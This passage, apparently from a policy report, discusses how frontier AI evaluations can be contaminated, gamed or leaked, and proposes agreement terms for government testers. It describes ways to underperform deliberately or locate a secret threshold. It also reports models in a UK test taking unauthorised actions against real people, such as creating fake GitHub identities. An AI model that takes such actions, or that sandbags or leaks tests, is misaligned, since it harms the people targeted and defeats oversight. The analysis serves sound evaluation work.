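| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
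|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Yes | 32 (estimate) | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | No | 44 | 60 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Limited access | 46 | 63 | No result |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified (74 to 79) but by 16 on PortBench (44 to 60). With PortBench as the audit benchmark and Opus 4.6 as the reference model, the excess gap is (74 − 44) − (79 − 60) = 11 points. DeepSeek may have trained the model for the public test, but the gap alone doesn't establish that.

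GPT-5.4 mini makes this conclusion doubtful. It scored almost the same as DeepSeek's model on both tests, and using it as the reference gives an excess gap of (74 − 44) − (73 − 41) = −2 points. PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones better than SWE-bench Verified does. DeepSeek's model also did much worse than Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. CAISI did not explain the difference between its results and DeepSeek's, and the scores alone don't establish a cause. An evaluator would also need to know how much task-specific training each of the three models had received.

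CAISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The company placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reported that the model was significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an uncontaminated software test that CAISI had created. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

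But US models also rank differently on the two software tests. Opus 4.8 scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 17 points lower on PortBench. The results on the non-public test are a good reason to doubt Z.ai's broad claim about coding, but they are not enough to show that the company trained for the public test.

CAISI combines its results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

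p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

If task-specific training raises a model's scores on public benchmarks, this formula counts the gain as higher ability. Most of the benchmarks behind the eight-month estimate for DeepSeek were public, so if DeepSeek trained for them more than US developers did, the true lag would be longer. CAISI could look for such training by estimating a model's ability from all but one of the benchmarks, predicting its score on the one left out, and comparing the prediction with the actual score. A model that did far better than predicted might have been trained for that benchmark, or might just be unusually good at that kind of work.

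With published weights, CAISI could also fine-tune several open models on the same practice tasks before testing them, as in train-before-test. It may not be able to do this with closed models. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the model with its built-in refusals in place, although anyone who downloads the weights can remove those refusals.

### What a classified test prevents and what can leak

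A classified test's tasks aren't on the internet, so developers can't copy them, commission close imitations or run the test privately thousands of times. But developers can still practise on the same kind of task. They know that the NSA's test measures cyber capabilities, and they can practise on public benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript software. If that practice makes a model better at real attacks, officials want the score to reflect the improvement.

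Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI found serious faults in many SWE-bench Verified problems partly because it could compare the problems, tests and original fixes. Few people can do this with a classified benchmark. In a test for dangerous capabilities, broken tasks make a model look safer. If a model can solve 80% of sound tasks but 30% of the test's tasks are impossible, it will score 0.7 × 80% = 56%, below a 60% threshold.

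The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for having the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The checks would add time and cost, but they would let people outside the NSA find broken tasks without making any tasks public.

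Even classified tasks can leak through the computers used for testing. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the Chinese models on cloud servers it controlled, but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. Its non-public questions therefore passed through other companies' systems. There is no evidence that anyone kept or trained on them, and CAISI's agreements may forbid it. Still, if questions leaked this way, only the US models would benefit. Running classified tests in a secure environment with access logs, as the White House framework reportedly requires, would reduce this risk.

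Live internet access creates another risk. Nolan reports that in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access during cybersecurity tests, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model that can do this could also post part of a test online, where a developer might later collect it as training data.

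A developer can also learn about a classified test from its results. Suppose the developer is told only whether each model version it submits scores above or below a secret threshold, and has a public test that closely tracks the classified one. By submitting a version that scores near the middle of the remaining range each time, it could locate the threshold to within one point on a 100-point scale in seven submissions, since 2⁷ = 128. Real tests are noisier, and few developers have so many suitable versions. But if officials share the results for each task, a developer can learn much more from a single test.

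Developers need evaluation results to fix their models, so officials can't withhold them all. The 2024 agreements provided for feedback on safety improvements. A reasonable compromise is to describe the weakness to the developer without sharing the tasks that exposed it, and then to test the fix with different tasks.

### When a low score is the better result

A developer wants a high score when advertising a model, but may prefer a low one when a high score could delay the model's release. It can get a low score without cheating, for example by postponing the model's cybersecurity training until after the review, or by choosing settings that limit how long the model works on each task. The government might then clear a weaker model than the one customers receive.

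A model whose true success rate is above a threshold can also score below it by chance. Suppose the threshold is 60% on a test of 100 tasks and a model's true success rate is 62%. The model will score below 60% about 30% of the time. If the developer can submit five almost identical versions, each tested on fresh tasks, there is about an 83% chance that at least one scores below the threshold (1 − 0.7⁵). Officials should therefore use the highest credible result from any closely related version, and not let the developer choose.

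A rule against training on test materials also has to cover training a model to fail leaked tasks. But not every training choice that lowers a score is suspicious. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data and the model can't carry out the attacks being tested, even after fine-tuning, the low score is accurate.

Some developers might welcome being above the threshold. Nolan reports concern that customers could prefer models that look "government-approved", and being reviewed could signal that a model is among the most capable. Developers may want different results, so officials need to ask about training that could have raised or lowered the score.

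Laws can avoid this incentive by using computing power instead of test scores. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can't get below these thresholds by having its model fail a test. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a small model trained heavily on cyberattacks could be more dangerous than a larger model trained on other things. A government could use computing power to decide which models to test, and use the test results to decide what safeguards those models need.

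### Proposed terms for an agreement

The following five terms are proposals and do not come from any published agreement. They would suit a voluntary agreement such as CAISI's, and most would also work for a private evaluator.

1. **Named checkpoint.** The developer identifies the submitted checkpoint by a version number and a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. It also states whether it plans to release the same checkpoint.
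2. **Disclosure statement.** When it submits the model, the developer describes all task-specific training in the areas the evaluator will test, including training meant to lower a score. It corrects any error within ten working days of finding it.
3. **No training with test materials.** The developer does not use test tasks, transcripts of the tests or results for individual tasks to train any model, choose training data or choose between versions. This also applies to its contractors and partners.
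4. **Notice of later training.** The developer tells the evaluator about any further training before it releases the model, and the evaluator may test the new version.
5. **Access for fine-tuning.** The evaluator may fine-tune the submitted checkpoint on data of its choice, or have the developer do so under its supervision. For a danger test, the highest credible score counts.

The disclosure statement needs some adjustment for a classified test, because a developer can't say whether it trained on tasks like the NSA's if it has never seen them. The evaluator should instead name broad areas, such as finding software weaknesses or breaking into networks, and ask how many practice tasks the model attempted in each.

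Searching for leaked tasks is harder, because the developer can't see the test and the government usually can't see the training data. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to study this kind of problem with the nonprofit OpenMined, in evaluations where the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential (NIST, *Announcement*, 2026).

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items on both their lists without revealing the rest. The government could list every 13-word sequence in its tasks, and the developer could do the same for its training data. The comparison would miss reworded tasks, and a match could reveal something classified, so only the government should see the result.

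The ban on training with test materials should not stop a developer from fixing a dangerous weakness. If evaluators find that a model will help attack hospitals, the developer should train it to refuse. The agreement could allow training based on the evaluator's general description of the problem, if the developer discloses the training and the evaluator retests the model with new tasks.

The agreement needs to specify which later training developers must report, because they often make small changes up to the day of release. It could require a retest after any further training in a tested area, or after any training that changed the score on an agreed public test by more than two standard errors of the difference between versions. For a model that scores about 50% on a 500-item test, that threshold is about 6 percentage points (2 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500)). A small correction to the model's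 tone would not normally require another month of testing.

Fine-tuning access is the hardest term to agree on. Developers will worry about giving outsiders access to their weights, and 30 days leaves little time to train a model, study its failures and test it again. Developers could ease both problems by running the training on their own computers while evaluators watch, and by handing over the disclosure statement on the first day.

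A developer can refuse all five terms, because CAISI's agreements and the White House framework are voluntary. It may also hesitate to describe its training to a government that has already taken a rival's models off the market. The Congressional Research Service says that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The agreement should therefore limit the statement to the areas under test, allow ranges instead of exact numbers for purchased tasks, and restrict who can read the statement. In return for the statement, the developer could get a firm date for a decision.

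The government could publish these terms while keeping its tests and developers' answers secret. It could also add a line to any result it releases, such as "checkpoint identified, disclosure statement received, evaluators did not fine-tune the model". Readers could then see whether a reassuring result came from a thorough evaluation, without learning any test tasks or training methods.
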